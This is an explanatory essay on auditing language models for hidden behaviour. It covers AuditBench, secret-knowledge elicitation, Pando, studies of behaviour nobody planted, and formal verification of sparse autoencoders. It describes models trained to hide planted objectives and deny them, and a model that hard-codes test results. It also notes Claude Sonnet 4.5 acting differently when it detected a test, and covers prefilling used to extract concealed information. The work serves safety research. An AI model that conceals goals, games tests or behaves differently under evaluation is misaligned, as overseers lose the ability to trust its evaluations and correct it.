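In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for one model in each pair. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses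 was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply (prefilling), with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
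| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly with the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. The gain needs some caution because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the tools on 6 of the 14 models in the easiest group.

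One of those six opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this in only 1 of 16 audits using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 by prefilling with a second model's help, without any access to activations.

An agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool supplies it. For example, one model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate may therefore reflect the agent's weaknesses as much as the tool's.

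Black-box methods also did best in an earlier benchmark, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The models had learned to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The best method was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is". The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also consistently helped the auditor, but less.

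### When the model will not explain itself

These results may favour black-box methods because the planted models reveal their biases too easily. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often models mentioned their planted bias and the success of black-box audits. The ranking of the tools might reverse for a model that hid its objective better.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance what each model would reveal. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each rule used between one and four of ten fields in the prompt, such as whether logging was off and whether a risk score exceeded 70. Some models learned to explain their real rule, others to give a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation. An agent then saw ten of a model's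 answers, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other answers.

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When their explanations were false or absent, gradient methods, which estimate how small changes to each field in the prompt would affect the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. These three methods mostly showed which fields and values were in the prompt, while gradients also showed which fields had affected the decision.

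Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can help. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that the tool adds about the model's next answer beyond what the model's earlier answers and explanations provide. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. The best possible predictor never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever is useless. When tools lowered success in *AuditBench*, the agent was probably wasting its limited effort on false leads.

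Another weakness of planted behaviours as tests is that white-box tools may find them more easily than behaviours that arise in ordinary training. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily recognised part of a model's representations.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. An AI investigator looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses,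 so the original names had caused it.

Such experiments provide correct answers to check predictions against, without anyone having to know the internal mechanism. A second AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15.

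Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve these predictions. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and when the researchers searched for better settings and prompts for the tools. This result is especially credible because the team included developers of two of the tools.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but not how they were connected. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the cause from concepts that appeared near each other.

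Karvonen and colleagues did not test patching or steering, because a predictor that could intervene might run something close to the experiment itself. Their result therefore counts against reading activations to find causes, but not against interventions. They had more success when they trained models on the outcomes of the experiments. These models became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on hint tests left out of the training.

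Developers have also used interventions to audit models. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model behaved differently if it detected signs of a test. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and then evaluated the model again. The vector exposed a problem with the evaluation that the model's good behaviour would have hidden, though it did not explain how the model recognises a test. Steering can also have side effects, so the steered model may behave differently from the unsteered model in a situation it did not recognise as a test.

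### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even if an explanation passes a test, a different one may pass it equally well. Consider a small network that receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether they differ. It has four neurons:

p = ReLU(a − b)

q = ReLU(b − a)

r = ReLU(a + b)

s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network's output is p + q + r − 2s, which is 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. An output above 0.5 counts as "different".

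If researchers set r and s to zero, p and q still get every answer right, and removing either one then causes a mistake. The pair therefore seems to explain the network completely: it subtracts the inputs in both orders. But r and s also get every answer right without p and q. Judging by that pair, the network appears to count the ones and then correct for the case where there are two. A search for a small, accurate circuit could stop at either pair. Researchers would notice that their explanation was incomplete if they removed the pair they had found, because the network would still answer correctly.

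Even when researchers have found all the relevant components, they may be unable to tell which algorithm the components carry out. Suppose another network first computes n = a + 2b, which has a different value for each of the four possible inputs. It then outputs

ReLU(n) − ReLU(n − 1) − ReLU(n − 2)

Suppose a network takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, and that an intermediate value n is 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on the pair of inputs. One researcher might claim that n just stores the inputs, and that the network compares them in the last step. Another might claim that n already holds the result, in a code where 1 and 2 mean "different" and 0 and 3 mean "equal". Both accounts correctly predict that if we replace n with its value from another run, the network will give that run's answer, so no such replacement can decide between them.

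We could reject the second account by requiring that a single threshold on n separate the two results. But this would also reject correct accounts of some other quantities, which language models seem to represent on circles and other curves. How many explanations pass depends on how complicated a code researchers will accept.

Replication does not solve this problem. The stability tests of Barez and colleagues would detect a search that returned p and q on one run and r and s on the next, but a search that always returned p and q would look stable.

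### What formal verification can guarantee

Most of these tests use a limited sample of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) developed a way to prove an upper limit on the error of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder for all inputs close to a given sentence.

They first showed why such a limit would be useful. In one example, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen were about pathogens. After a small change in wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture. Someone screening requests by these features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

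To measure this effect more generally, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after paraphrasing. After they replaced one word with a synonym, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 kept roughly 11 of the 20, and one for Gemma 2 2B kept 17 or 18. After they reworded the whole sentence, the numbers fell to about 5 and 14. These are averages over layers, and other paraphrases could preserve fewer features.

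Some of these changes may be faithful. Dictionary synonyms often do not quite fit the sentence, and replacing a single word changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21% of the time. If the model processes the new sentence differently, accurate features should change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the gap between the model and its substitute directly. For a sparse autoencoder, they looked for the smallest number δ such that

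|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ

holds for every number in the activation h, and for every h in a chosen set. To find an upper limit for δ, they used verification software that encloses all possible errors over the whole set. Searching for especially bad cases gave a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in the later layers, so the growing error there is not just a result of overly cautious software.

The guarantee depends on which activations are in the set. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of sampled paraphrases at each layer and included everything between them. The set may therefore contain mixtures that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase could still fall outside it. To verify a whole model, the outputs certified for one layer would have to fit inside the set tested at the next. They do not fit yet, and for one layer of GPT-2 the set was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff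 also assume that attention can be understood directly from its patterns, but circuit tracing has shown that those patterns leave much unexplained.

Retraining a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder with the verifier's error limit as part of the loss reduced the limit by about 90% and the average number of features active at a time by 81%, to about 14. However, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest under every change in the set. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording. They add that even a faithful substitute may lack a feature for something dangerous.

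An approximate explanation can be useful without any guarantee. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had considerable errors, but researchers used it to predict the effect of swapping "Texas" for "California". If an auditor follows a misleading feature, a few more prompts will usually expose the mistake. The lack of a guarantee matters much more when a developer wants to declare a model safe because no alarming feature appeared, particularly if users can choose the wording of their prompts.

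### Three views of what to aim for

Supporters of ambitious interpretability want to reverse-engineer models completely. Their best argument is that a partial explanation cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part of the model it leaves unexplained. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse models, proposed in 2025 that the field start with fairly loose tests of features and circuits and make them stricter as methods improve. That would let researchers measure progress long before they fully understand a large model.

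The strongest evidence against this programme is ARC's failure to fully explain a network with only 432 weights. Weight-sparse models might avoid this difficulty, but so far sparsity has reduced their capability.

Sceptics such as Lillicrap and Kording doubt that large networks can be compressed into terms that people understand, because so much of what they store can't be derived from a short set of rules. Current explanations support this doubt, since explaining the prediction of one token can take hundreds of thousands of neurons. But some behaviours of large models have a compact description. For example, researchers prevented broad misalignment in a Qwen model by removing a small set of directions. This would be surprising if everything that matters in a network were spread over countless unrelated details. However, a result about one behaviour in one model doesn't show how much of the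 rest could be described as briefly.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a pragmatic programme in 2025. The team does not think researchers need to understand powerful models completely to make them safer. It recommends choosing tasks that researchers can study on current models and that resemble the problems expected from future ones, such as finding a planted objective. It also recommends using whichever method works, even if that method does not examine the model's activations. The best argument for this programme is that it gives quick feedback. If asking the model works better than using a sparse autoencoder, researchers find out and can change course.

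The pragmatic programme depends on success at these tasks carrying over to the real problem, and the audit benchmarks cast doubt on whether it does. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools that helped with one group of models made results worse with others that had learned the same behaviours in a different way. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools for their success in audits of planted behaviour, but none helped predict behaviour that nobody had planted.
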